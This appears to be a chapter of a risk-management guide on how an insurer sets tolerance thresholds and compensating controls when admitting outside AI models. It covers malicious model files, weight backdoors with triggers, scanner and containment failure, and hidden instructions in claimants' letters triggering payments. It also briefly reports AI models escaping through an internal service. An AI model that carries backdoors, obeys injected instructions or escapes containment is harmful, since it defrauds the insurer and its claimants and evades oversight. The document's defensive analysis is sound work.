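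## How are tolerance thresholds set?

Before the insurer can enforce a limit on a model, someone has to decide how strict it should be. The board first considers this in terms of customers and money, but the final limit has to be a condition that an engineer can check.

### From the board's statement to the engineer's rule

The companion guide by Quinn and colleagues splits this work between three levels of an organisation. Senior leaders state the risk appetite, managers turn it into tolerance statements with measurable limits, and the people who run each system work out the technical requirements. In one of the guide's invented examples, a government agency's leaders want to protect its most important systems from known flaws, so the tolerance statement gives staff 14 days to patch any flaw with a severity score of 10.

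Suppose the insurer's board wants to use outside AI models to settle claims faster, but has little appetite for exposing claimants' medical details. To turn that into a rule, the company has to make six choices:

1. Which harm the rule covers. Code execution, data theft and backdoors each need a separate limit.
2. Which deployment tier it applies to, meaning how much the model can reach and affect.
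3. What to measure, such as the yearly chance of an incident, the expected loss in dollars or the number of claims that one incident could expose.
4. Where to set the limit.
5. Who approves models under the rule. This should be someone who answers for the harm, because a claims team under pressure to work faster has a reason to play down the risk.
6. What staff must do if they find a breach of the limit.

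OWASP advises companies to write down their oversight tiers, the actions an AI system may never take on its own and the rules for handling data, and then to build these into technical policy. The insurer might use four tiers, with illustrative limits like these:

| Tier | What the model can reach | Example of a limit | Approver | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | Public or invented data, with no outside connection | No company data on the machine | Research team leader | Wipe the machine |
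| Internal use | Ordinary company documents, with output only for staff | No medical data | Security manager | Take the model offline and check the logs |
| Production | Claimants' letters, with output that influences payments | At most a 1% chance a year of a successful attack | Head of claims, with the security manager's agreement | Stop the model and recheck the claims it handled |
| Agent with privileges | Databases, email or payment systems | Access to one claim at a time | The executive responsible for customer data | Cancel the agent's login and find out what it sent |

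The tier depends on the deployment rather than the model. The overnight summariser belongs in the production tier, even though its machine has no network connection, because claims handlers rely on its summaries. The version that sends emails is an agent with privileges, so it needs new approval from someone more senior.

Staff can't observe a 1% yearly chance directly, so they need other measurements to warn them that the risk may exceed its limit. Quinn and colleagues call these key risk indicators. The insurer could track how many of its model servers fail a monthly test of the network block, and review its controls if more than one fails.

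A company's existing tolerance levels for ordinary software may not suit AI. Kressel and colleagues recommend reassessing them specifically for AI risks.

### Risk matrices

Many companies set limits with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff place each risk in a cell, and the cell's score or colour determines what they do about it.

The main criticism of matrices is that they can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score. It scores likelihood as 1 if the yearly chance is below 1%, 2 if between 1% and 10%, and 3 if higher. It scores severity as 1 for a loss below $1 million, 2 for $1 million to $10 million, and 3 for anything larger.

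| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | $9 million | 1 × 2 = 2 | $81,000 |
| B | 1.1% | $1.1 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $12,100 |

Risk B gets twice the score of risk A, but its expected loss is less than a sixth as large. The cells are also so wide that a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $10 million would both score 4, although the second has an expected loss 100 times greater.

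Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these problems mathematically and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the more likely risks tend to be the less severe ones, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Security risks often follow that pattern, since minor incidents are common and disasters are rare. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) argues that untrained risk managers are turning AI risk management into a "checklist placebo".

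Defenders of risk matrices reply that a matrix is mainly a tool for discussion. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but he finds them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data.

The evidence on how well people read risk matrices is mixed. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on communicating risk, reports that members of the public using one common design got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. It also found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

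*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. The experiments used the likelihood scale from the UK's national risk register, in which each category is about five times as likely as the one before. Labelling such categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5, improved understanding, but a matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text. Clearer labels also don't fix the ranking errors Cox described, which come from sorting risks into cells.

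A decision tree uses a series of questions, rather than scores, to choose an action. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes one such method for deciding which software flaws to fix, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has made it the main method for civilian federal agencies. The insurer could ask first whether a model's folder contains code, then whether the model will read medical data, and finally whether it can send messages. The answers still depend on someone's judgement about where to draw each line, but two engineers who follow the same tree should reach the same action.

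### Estimates of loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces ratings with estimates of how often losses happen and how much they cost. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes it as one of the most established quantitative methods for cyber risk. FAIR breaks each estimate into parts:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

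loss magnitude = primary loss + secondary loss

Threat event frequency is how often an attack happens, and vulnerability is the chance that an attack leads to a loss. Primary losses include downtime and the cost of containing the attack. Secondary losses come later, for example from lawsuits, fines and departing customers.

Quinn and colleagues give a calculation of this kind for a health system with 12,000 records. Staff estimate a 70% chance that a particular criminal group will attack and a 30% chance that the attack will succeed, so the chance of a loss is 21%. The loss would be about $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it. The exposure is therefore between $273,000 and $525,000, before any secondary losses.

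Analysts often enter ranges instead of single figures. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks random values from those ranges thousands of times and records the resulting losses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) used 10,000 rounds to model the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The average simulated loss was $92.58 million, and 5% of the simulated losses were above $122.03 million.

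Critics usually object that nobody can measure the inputs. FAIR's supporters answer that a company makes an estimate whenever it approves a model, and that writing the numbers down lets other people challenge them. The rigour of a quantitative method can also improve understanding even when the result is uncertain, according to an international standard quoted by Quinn and colleagues. Quinn and colleagues suggest training experts to judge their own uncertainty, for example by asking whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies within their range. A company can also average several experts' estimates and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

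These practices improve the guesses, but they can't replace missing data. Quinn and colleagues themselves warn that risk analysis without supporting data is little more than a guess, and a result such as $273,000 can look more reliable than it is.

A second objection to FAIR is that it counts only financial losses. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) makes this criticism, though it credits the method with expressing uncertainty well. If a claimant's psychiatric history leaks, the insurer's estimate includes the fine and the legal costs but not the harm to the claimant, unless the insurer pays for it. The insurer could also set a separate limit on the number of people an incident may affect.

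### Fixed prohibitions and proxies

Setting a fixed prohibition doesn't require an estimate of likelihood or cost. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a healthcare provider that accepts that some devices don't yet support advanced authentication but requires it for all critical business applications. The insurer's ban on loading pickle files outside an isolated machine is also a fixed prohibition.

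Critics object that such rules treat trivial and serious risks alike, and may block a useful model that would have done no harm. Supporters reply that a program can enforce the rules, and that a team can't get around them with an optimistic estimate. This reply is strongest when following the rules takes little effort, as when staff can convert a pickle file to safetensors.

A prohibition usually applies to something easier to observe than the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers instead tend to set limits on what a model can do, and regulators on how much computation went into training it. Both are easier to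 measure than risk, but they can be inaccurate proxies for how much harm a model would cause.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set the proxies, then basing decisions mainly on the proxies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model crosses it.

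The insurer can follow the same approach. Its managers might set a limit of 1% a year for successful attacks, then work out which file formats, producers and network connections would keep the company below it. The engineer would only have to check those. A missing signature is also a proxy, though a rather weak one.

### The yearly chance of a compromise

A small risk from each model can become a large one across a whole company. To calculate the total, the insurer needs four numbers:

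- N, the number of models it admits in a year
- p, the share of those models that contain an attack
- d, the chance that its checks detect the attack before the model goes into use
- q, the chance that containment fails, given that detection has already failed

For an attack to succeed, a model has to contain one, the checks have to miss it and containment has to fail. The chance of this for any one model is p(1 − d)q, so the chance that the model causes no compromise is 1 − p(1 − d)q. If the models are independent of each other, the chance that none of them causes a compromise is that number multiplied by itself N times. The yearly chance of at least one compromise is therefore

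1 − (1 − p(1 − d)q)ᴺ

Suppose the insurer admits 200 models a year, 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, and the checks detect 80% of attacks. If containment fails for 10% of the attacks that get past the checks, the chance that any one model causes an uncontained attack is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 50,000. For 200 models, the chance of at least one uncontained attack in a year is about 0.4%.

The expected number of compromises is Np(1 − d)q. Multiplying this by the cost of a compromise, here $5 million, gives the expected yearly loss.

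| Containment | q | Yearly chance of a compromise | Within a 1% limit? | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.4% | Yes | $20,000 |
| Fails half the time, because one skilled attacker can defeat both layers | 0.5 | 2.0% | No | $100,000 |
| None | 1 | 3.9% | No | $200,000 |

This is a FAIR calculation in another form. The threat event frequency is Np, or 0.2 attacks a year, and the vulnerability is (1 − d)q.

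A 1% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $50,000, so a $50,000 limit on expected loss would give the same three answers. The two limits can give different answers when the size of the loss changes. If an agent with access to the whole claims database could cause a $50 million loss, the first row would still meet the 1% limit, but its expected loss would rise to $200,000, which is above the $50,000 limit.

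The insurer can also work backwards from the 1% limit. With the same N, p and d, it stays within the limit if q is no more than about 0.25, so containment has to stop at least three out of four attacks that get past the checks. If the insurer can't get q below 0.5, it can admit only about 100 models a year.

Each harm needs its own calculation because d varies so much from one to another. Scanners catch many known attacks in pickle files, but no test detects backdoors reliably enough to justify a value like 0.8. If the insurer assumes it would detect no backdoors and keeps the other figures the same, containment has to stop about 95% of them to meet the same limit.

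### When one attacker defeats both layers

The difference between 0.4% and 2% comes from one easy mistake. A company tests its scanner and containment separately, finds that the scanner misses 20% of attacks and that 10% get through containment, and multiplies the two rates to get 2%. That is correct only if the attacks the scanner misses are no more likely than average to get through containment.

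In a hypothetical set of 1,000 malicious models, skilled attackers made 100, and these get past both the scanner and the containment. The other 900 are copies of old attacks. The scanner misses 100 of the copies, but containment stops them all. The scanner therefore misses 200 of the 1,000 models, so d is 0.8. Containment fails against 100 of the 1,000, which matches the company's 10% test result.

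Only 200 models reach containment, and half of these come from the attackers who can defeat it. The right value of q is therefore 0.5, even though both tests were accurate. As a result, 100 models get through both layers, whereas the company would expect 20, or 2% of all the models.

To estimate q properly, the insurer should test its containment with attacks that have already got past its scanner. It should also look for weaknesses that the two layers share. If the scanner, the firewall settings and the logs all depend on one administrator's account, an attacker who steals that account can disable all three. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly notes that an attacker who controls the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs could let selected requests through while the system still looks normal to security monitoring.

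Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. For example, a new way to hide code from a scanner does not help an attacker get around a server's lack of internet access.

The models may not be independent either. Suppose the insurer has no containment, and its 200 models belong to 20 families of 10, each based on the same original model. If an attack affects either a whole family or none of it, there are 20 separate chances of an attack instead of 200. The yearly chance of a compromise falls from 3.9% to about 0.4%, but a compromise now involves 10 models and could cost $50 million. The expected loss is still $200,000. If the insurer set a limit only on the chance of a compromise, this arrangement would look much safer than it is.

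### How poorly anyone knows p

The value of 1 in 1,000 for p was only an illustration. The published counts don't provide a better one because they cover different periods and measure different things.

The detection system in *Models Are Codes* found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 0.013%. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models after a scan of 1.41 million repositories, which is about 3.7% if each model has its own repository. An older Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

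The next table puts each figure into the formula, with N at 200 and d at 0.8.

| Basis for p | p | Yearly chance if q = 0.1 | Yearly chance if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models identified as malicious | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Models that can run arbitrary code | 0.8% | 3% | 15% |
| Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 3.7% | 14% | 52% |

The lower two rows greatly overstate the danger, because most code a model runs is harmless. The top row may understate it, because it includes only the attacks that one system found. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more malware samples from real use, including one that opened a reverse shell.

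The word "malicious" also needs a definition. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) applies it to a model that performs any dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command, and then looks for models that do so without the user's knowledge. Counting every such operation would give a much higher p than also requiring evidence of bad intent.

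None of these counts is specific to the models that a particular company chooses. The insurer selects its models deliberately and probably prefers popular ones from established developers. That could make its p lower, but an attacker who wants to reach insurers will imitate those models. The counts also cover only hidden code, not backdoors in the weights.

The insurer can't get a good estimate from its own history. To be 95% confident that the chance of a compromise is low enough to meet the 1% limit, it would need about 60,000 admissions without a compromise. At 200 models a year, that would take 300 years, and staff would have to notice every compromise.

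The other inputs are also uncertain. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, an Oxford study, found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure how well security controls work. Comparing companies doesn't easily solve this, because simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious, as Woods and Böhme show in *SoK*. For example, a company that expects attacks may spend more on security and also suffer more attacks, which would make the spending look harmful.

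The formula can still help, because the insurer only has to know whether p is above or below the value at which its decision changes. With q at 0.1, the insurer stays within the 1% limit as long as fewer than about 1 in 400 models contain an attack. With q at 0.5, the figure is about 1 in 2,000. The uncertainty doesn't matter much if nearly every plausible estimate falls on the same side, but if the estimates fall on both sides, the insurer shouldn't choose one because it gives the answer it wants.

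In that case, the company is usually better off changing something it controls. It can't reduce the share of malicious models on a hub, but it can admit fewer models, improve containment, replace the estimate with a fixed rule, or limit how much an attack could cost.

### Expected loss or worst-case loss

An average loss doesn't show how large the worst losses could be. Suppose 95% of compromises would cost the insurer $1 million and the other 5% would cost $81 million. The average is still $5 million, so the expected yearly losses in the earlier table don't change. But if the insurer has only $60 million to absorb losses, a single $81 million compromise would bankrupt it.

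Expected loss works well for harms that are frequent, small and repairable. If a model used for internal documents occasionally causes an hour of downtime, the costs average out over the year, and the company can compare them with the cost of prevention. Quinn and colleagues point out that a moderate loss every week may add up to more than a rare major one.

A limit on worst-case loss is better when a single event could ruin the company or cause harm that money can't repair, such as the publication of medical records. It is also better when p is very uncertain but engineers can cap the damage. The insurer can be sure that a credential for one claim won't open 500,000 claims, even if it doesn't know how many models are malicious.

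Suppose each exposed claim costs the insurer $100. An agent that can read the whole database could cause a $50 million loss. If the agent can reach only the 3,000 claims it handles each week, and staff would notice a leak within a week, the loss is at most $300,000. An engineer can test the access limit by trying to open other claims with the agent's login. Detection within a week is harder to guarantee, so the insurer might assume a leak would last a month and use $1.3 million instead.

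Companies sometimes limit a percentile of yearly losses, also called value at risk, as a middle ground between the average and the worst case. This works badly for rare events. Even with no containment, the illustrative insurer would have no compromise in about 96% of years, so the 95th percentile of its yearly losses would be zero whether a compromise cost $5 million or $500 million. The insurer should instead ask how large the loss would be if an attack succeeded.

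A worst-case limit can also be misused, because somebody can always imagine a worse event. If the company has to plan for every attack anybody can describe, it will refuse every model. The limit should therefore apply to damage that the controls can realistically cap, such as the number of claims a login can open or the largest payment the software will make without human approval. Past incidents offer some guidance on the size of losses beyond that cap. Woods and Böhme find that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional in size, so the insurer can learn something from other kinds of business loss.

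### What refusing a model costs

If a company sets its threshold by harm alone, it will always have reason to refuse more models, since a model it doesn't run can't harm it. But refusing a model also means giving up any benefits it would have brought. Quinn and colleagues note that an appetite statement can identify areas where an organisation should pursue new ideas and accept some loss, as long as doing so doesn't endanger lives or break the law.

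Refusing a model means losing the difference between its value and the value of the next best option. If a signed model from a known developer summarises letters almost as well, the insurer loses very little by refusing the pseudonymous uploader's version. Refusing the only model that can read handwritten medical notes in Welsh might make claimants wait weeks longer.

Suppose each of the insurer's 200 models is worth $20,000 a year more than the next best option. With q at 0.5, each model adds $500 to the expected loss. To meet the 1% limit by refusing models, the insurer would have to refuse about 100, giving up $2 million in value to avoid $50,000 in expected losses, which is a bad trade on expected loss alone. The insurer could still justify the limit if a compromise might cost far more than $5 million, or if it would harm people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. Otherwise,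 it should look for a cheaper way to comply. Reducing q to 0.25 would let it keep all 200 models, and would be worth any price below $2 million a year.

False alarms have a similar cost. At its error rate in the PickleBall tests, ModelScan would wrongly flag about 13 of the insurer's 200 models, and refusing them all would cost about $260,000 a year. Without containment, a scanner that caught 80% of attacks would reduce the expected loss from $1 million to $200,000, saving far more than the refusals cost. If containment worked nine times in ten, the scanner would reduce the expected loss only from $100,000 to $20,000, which is less than the cost of the refusals. The insurer would do better to have somebody examine the 13 models before deciding.

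## When can other controls replace a missing signature?

A company can accept other controls in place of a signature if, together, they protect it about as well as the signature would. This is often possible when the company knows who made the model but the producer hasn't signed it. If the company doesn't know who made the model, none of the usual controls will reveal it, so the company has to limit the harm the model could do.

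### The formal tests

The clearest tests come from two texts on general computer security. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2020 guide, gives US government agencies a standard list of controls, called a baseline, and explains how to adapt it. An agency may use a compensating control if it can't use a control on the list but still needs the protection. Common reasons, according to NIST, are that the original control is technically infeasible, isn't cost effective, or would interfere with the agency's work.

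The agency has to explain in writing why it couldn't use the original control and how the substitute meets the same requirement. It must also assess and accept any risk the substitute brings, and responsible officials must approve the reasons. In one of NIST's examples, a small organisation that can't split a sensitive job between two people might instead audit the work more often or screen its staff more thoroughly. NIST notes that it may take several substitutes to match one original control.

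PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is stricter. PCI SSC is the council that sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards. Under its standard, a compensating control must:

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- give a similar level of defence against the same risk
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- deal with any extra risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement
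- work now and in future, since it can't make up for a task that somebody failed to do in the past

The company must also document a legitimate technical or business constraint. *All About INFI*, a PCI SSC presentation by O'Connor and Bloomfield, rules out two excuses, convenience to please customers and poor planning. Its example is an invented rule that staff must cycle to work every day to limit air pollution. A company that provides a shuttle bus in bad weather has a compensating control because the bus still limits pollution. An employee who drives a quad bike gets to work but has broken the rule without serving its purpose.

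A high score on a test of summaries can't replace a signature. It shows that a model is useful to the claims team, but not who made the model or whether anyone has altered it. Companies seem to replace identity checks particularly often. O'Connor and Bloomfield cite a questionnaire for assessment firms in which 123 examples of compensating controls concerned identifying and authenticating users, compared with 68 for protecting stored card data.

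If the claims team had already run the model for two months before asking for an exception, the exception could cover only future use. Staff would have to investigate those two months as a possible breach.

The *Essential Eight maturity model*, from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), takes a similar approach to eight basic security measures. It advises organisations to keep exceptions few and narrow, document and approve them, and review them regularly. An organisation that uses exceptions appropriately can still count as meeting the model. ASD tells assessors to check that any compensating controls give an equivalent level of protection.

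Nobody wrote these texts with model signatures in mind, and perhaps none of them binds the insurer when it summarises letters. But the insurer can use their tests in its own rule.

### Why a mandatory control does not count

PCI SSC explains this condition with an example about passwords. Companies must encrypt administrators' passwords sent over a network. A company that fails to do this can't substitute its rules on complex passwords or on locking accounts after failed attempts, because those rules don't stop anyone from reading an intercepted password and the company already had to follow them.

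The claims team's original plan has the same problem. The team offered to convert the weights to safetensors and delete the Python code, but the insurer now requires safe formats for every production model, signed or not. Following that rule adds no extra protection to compensate for the missing signature.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose 1 in 10,000 signed models from known producers contains an attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 unsigned models, and the mandatory controls stop 98% of attacks in both groups. The chance that a given model causes a successful attack is then

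- signed: 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 1 in 500,000
- unsigned: 1/1,000 × 0.02 = 1 in 50,000

The unsigned model is still ten times as risky, and would be with any other figure in place of 98%. To make up the difference, the team needs an extra control that stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the mandatory controls, and those attacks may come from the most skilled attackers.

PCI SSC lets a company count a control as compensating if the control is already required elsewhere but not for the item in question. The insurer requires an offline machine for isolated research but not for production models, so running the summariser offline would count under this rule.

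A company can also combine existing requirements with new measures. PCI SSC gives the example of a flaw that attackers can reach over the network and the supplier hasn't yet fixed. The company could put the faulty system on a separate part of its network, limit which devices can connect to it, and monitor all traffic to it.

### What a signature does, and what can do it instead

A signature shows three things: the model's origin (which identity vouched for the files), integrity in transit (nobody changed the files between signing and the company's first download), and integrity after receipt (nobody has changed them since). Most substitutes cover at most one of these.

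| Substitute | Origin | Integrity in transit | Integrity after receipt | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from a separate channel | Only if the company knows who runs the channel | Yes | Yes, if staff recheck it before each load | Reveal changes from before the producer computed the hash |
| Comparison of independent copies | No | Partly | No | Detect a change that reached every copy |
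| Pinned internal copy, signed by the company | No | No | Yes | Show what happened before the company received the files |
| Conversion to a non-executable format | No | No | No | Remove a backdoor |
| Isolated loading | No | No | No | Make the model's output trustworthy |
| Behavioural tests | No | No | No | Rule out behaviour that nobody tested for |
| Reduced privileges | No | No | No | Prevent misuse of the access that remains |
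| Monitoring | No | No | No | Recognise every attack, or undo the harm |

A SHA-256 hash is as good as a signature at detecting changes, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But the company needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. The hub's page shows a hash for each file, but if an attacker takes over the uploader's account and replaces the files, the page will show the hashes of the new files. If the producer also publishes the hashes on its own website, the attacker would have to tamper with that site too.

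The insurer's uploader could post the hashes on a social media account under the same pseudonym. A match would suggest one person controls both accounts, but the insurer still wouldn't know who that person is.

Staff can compare copies of a model without the producer's help. They might download it from the hub and from a mirror site, then find a copy that a university saved six months ago. If all three match, either nobody has altered the files or somebody altered them before the university saved its copy. A mirror that copies from the hub automatically adds little, because it would also copy a file that an attacker had replaced. The university's copy is better evidence, since someone who broke into the hub last week couldn't have changed it.

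### What the company's own signature records

Once the insurer has received the files, it can protect them itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of the model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. The insurer can store its approved copy there, sign it with its own key and have the loading program check the signature. CoSAI recommends checking just before the program loads the files into memory, as well as after the download.

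The insurer's signature records that the insurer approved these files. It doesn't recover the model's original provenance, because the insurer never saw the training. If the uploader planted a backdoor, the signature only protects the backdoored files from further changes.

Staff in other departments might assume that a valid signature came from the producer. To prevent this, the insurer can sign a statement that the producer is unknown, that the approval covers only offline summaries, and that it ends on a certain date. The insurer can also use a separate key for models approved under an exception, and set its admission policy to accept that key only on the offline machine.

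### Measures that only limit harm

The other five substitutes in the table do none of the things a signature does. They can still reduce the harm from an altered or malicious model, though some, such as behavioural tests, are weak against backdoors. Converting model files changes their hashes, so staff need to check the original files first and then record the hashes of the converted ones.

Whether limiting harm can replace a signature is debatable and depends on the rule's purpose. Containment can help to meet a rule meant to prevent harm from altered or malicious models, but a rule meant to establish who made a model requires evidence of identity. PCI SSC's wording favours counting containment, because the test is whether the substitute offsets the risk that the original requirement was meant to address.

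The broader reading is more useful for deciding whether to run a model, as long as the containment is dependable. But it may leave the insurer with nobody to contact after an incident if the model came from a pseudonymous uploader. The insurer could ask a known producer for an explanation, demand a fix or sue.

### A known producer who hasn't signed

Suppose a university hospital that already works with the insurer offers it a model for reading handwritten notes. The hospital doesn't sign its models. An engineer at the insurer calls the research group on the number in the hospital's contract, and a researcher reads out the model's hash, which matches that of the downloaded file.

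The call establishes who vouched for the file and that nobody changed it on the way. The insurer's own signature can protect it from then on. Together, the two come close to what a signature from the hospital would provide. The main differences are that somebody has to call again for every new release, and that an auditor can't verify a note of a phone call as easily as a signature.

As with a signature, staff would still be relying on the hospital's own security, and they should write that down.

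### A full exception for the claims model

The pseudonymous uploader is a harder case. Suppose the uploader hasn't answered two requests to sign the files and give a name. The base model's developer signs its releases, so the insurer tests the signed base model as an alternative. The base model omits an important fact from 58 of 500 summaries, compared with 14 for the uploader's version.

The insurer could fine-tune the signed base model on its own letters, and it would then know the resulting model's recent history. But this will take until March 2027, so the claims team asks for an exception until then. ASD (2025) similarly recommends compensating controls for old computer systems while the organisation upgrades them.

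PCI SSC's worksheet for compensating controls has entries for the constraint, the purpose of the original control, the substitutes, the added risk, how the company tested the substitutes and how it will maintain them. In June 2026, PCI SSC added guidance that the documentation shouldn't rely on unwritten background knowledge, and that assessors can't assess controls they helped design. The insurer's exception follows the worksheet and adds entries for trust, responsibility and time limits. A real exception would name people as well as their jobs.

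| Entry | Exception 14: letter summaries |
|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | Every model must carry its producer's signature. This model has none. |
| Purpose of the requirement | To know who vouches for a model and to detect any change to its files |
| Constraint | The uploader hasn't replied to two requests. The signed base model makes about four times as many serious omissions. Our own version won't be ready until March 2027. |
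| What we checked | Two engineers downloaded the files ten days apart over different networks and got the same hashes. The weights differ only slightly from those of the signed base model, which supports the uploader's account of where they came from. A trigger scanner found nothing. Reviewers compared 500 summaries with the original letters. |
| What we took on trust | The uploader's identity and honesty; the description of the training data as "insurance text"; that nobody altered the files before our first download; that the model has no backdoor |
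| Mandatory controls, which don't count | Safetensors weights, no code from the publisher |
| Compensating controls | The model runs on an offline machine with no tools or passwords. A handler reads the original letter before approving any payment above $2,000. Handlers also reread a random 5% of the letters behind smaller payments. The loading program checks our own signature before every load. |
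| How we tested them | A security engineer who didn't build the machine tried to reach outside servers from it and to load an altered file. Every attempt failed. |
| Maintenance | The security team repeats these tests every month. The claims manager reports the results of the rereading each week. |
| Residual risk | A backdoor could hide signs of fraud in claims of up to $2,000. We might lose about $180,000 before we had a 90% chance of noticing. A flaw in the loading program could also let the model's files run code on the offline machine. |
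| Owner | Claims manager |
| Approver | Head of claims, with the security manager's agreement |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Withdrawal conditions | We stop using the model if it tries to make an outside connection, if a scanner finds a trigger, if rereading reveals a suspicious omission, if the hub removes the model as malicious, if a suitable signed model becomes available, or if anyone changes the model's files, task or access. |

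The entry on trust keeps later readers from mistaking a list of successful checks for evidence that the uploader is honest.

The $180,000 estimate comes from the random rereading. If a fraudster files n small claims that contain the trigger, the chance that a handler rereads at least one of the letters is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of noticing is 64% for 20 claims and 90% for 45. But a handler who rereads a letter may not notice what the summary left out. If handlers notice only half of the omissions, the insurer in effect checks 2.5% of the claims and needs about 90 claims for a 90% chance of noticing. At $2,000 each, those claims would cost $180,000.

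If the head of claims finds that too high, rereading 10% of the letters would halve it. Lowering the payment limit to $1,000 would also halve it, but handlers would have to read more letters in full.

Checking the output against a second model's might work better still. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing models trained on different data, because a compromised one may give noticeably different results. The insurer could also run the signed base model on every letter and have a handler read the letter whenever one summary includes an important fact that the other leaves out. The base model wasn't trained on the uploader's examples, so it is unlikely to react to the same trigger.

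In the test of 500 letters, the two models made 72 serious omissions between them. At that rate, staff would need to read up to about 430 of 3,000 letters a week, compared with at most 150 for the random checks. In return, the base model would expose a hidden fact unless it happened to omit the same fact, which should happen in at most about 12% of cases. The fraudster's first claim would therefore have a roughly 88% chance of triggering a check. A backdoor in the base model itself could still affect both summaries.

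### The same exception with access to payments

In January, the claims team asks to let the model pay claims of up to $2,000 on its own. The files still match their hashes, and the insurer's signature on them is still valid. But most of the controls in the exception no longer work, and PCI SSC warns that a compensating control's effectiveness depends on its environment.

| Control in the exception | After the model gains access to payments |
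|---|---|
| Offline machine | The machine needs a connection to the payment system |
| No tools or passwords | The model has a payment tool and a login to use it |
| Handlers read letters for large payments | Still in place, but no handler approves the small ones |
| Random rereading for small payments | Handlers find a bad decision after the money has gone |
| The company's own signature | Still detects changes to the files, but not a bad payment |

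Before the change, a backdoor could only mislead a handler, but now it could make the model pay claims with no handler involved. If 2,500 of the week's 3,000 letters concern small claims, a model that paid the maximum on all of them would pay out $5 million that week.

Instructions hidden in claimants' letters could now trigger payments too, and the exception's estimate of $180,000 took no account of them.

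The exception therefore fails PCI SSC's tests, since the remaining controls don't provide a similar level of defence or deal with the added risk. The team can't fill the gap by limiting the model to one claim at a time, because the insurer already requires that for every agent with privileges. The head of claims can't approve the change either, because approval at this tier has to come from the executive responsible for customer data. The exception ends as soon as the model's access changes, under its own withdrawal conditions.

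The team could apply for a new exception with controls that act before the insurer pays. For example, an ordinary program could check each payment against the claimant's policy and stop all the model's payments once they reach $10,000 in a day. If staff reviewed the payments every week, the insurer could lose at most $70,000 before a review. The executive might accept that if the model couldn't change the cap and the reviewers could recognise a fraudulent payment.

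If the model also handled card numbers, the payment card standard might apply to it directly. An assessor would then have to evaluate any compensating controls for that standard every year.

### Exceptions that become permanent

Critics of exceptions say that temporary ones tend to become permanent. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of 200 US security leaders, all of whose organisations had granted exceptions in the past year. Of these exceptions, 63% were formal and 36% were informal workarounds, and the article concludes that far too many are permanent. This is weak evidence, because the survey's sponsor, Replica Cyber, sells a security platform and Barracuda published the results on a company blog. But the insurer's exception could still become permanent. If the insurer's own model isn't ready in March, the uploader's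 model will still be working, and nobody on the claims team will want to switch it off.

A deployment can also change while the document granting its exception stays the same. An engineer might open a connection for software updates and forget to close it, or busy handlers might stop rereading letters. The insurer therefore repeats its network tests every month. OpenAI's models escaped through an internal service in July 2026, and a single test before launch wouldn't catch such a service if somebody added it later.

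The risk from exceptions also adds up. Suppose the insurer's 200 ordinary models have a combined 0.4% chance of a compromise in a year, as calculated earlier, and the company's limit is 1%. Suppose also that 1 in 100 models admitted under an exception contains an attack, the checks detect none of these attacks, and containment fails against 1 in 10 of them. Each exception then adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a compromise. The insurer could grant six exceptions and stay just within its limit, but a seventh would exceed it, even if each exception looked reasonable on its own.

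The usual remedies are a central register, regular reviews and approval by someone senior. Kean University's *Exception Management Policy* uses all three. Requesters must supply a business justification and a risk analysis. Security staff keep the register and review it every quarter, the chief information officer approves high-risk exceptions, and the owners of the affected data must also agree. The insurer could also use the register to see how many exceptions it had granted and how much of its yearly limit they used.

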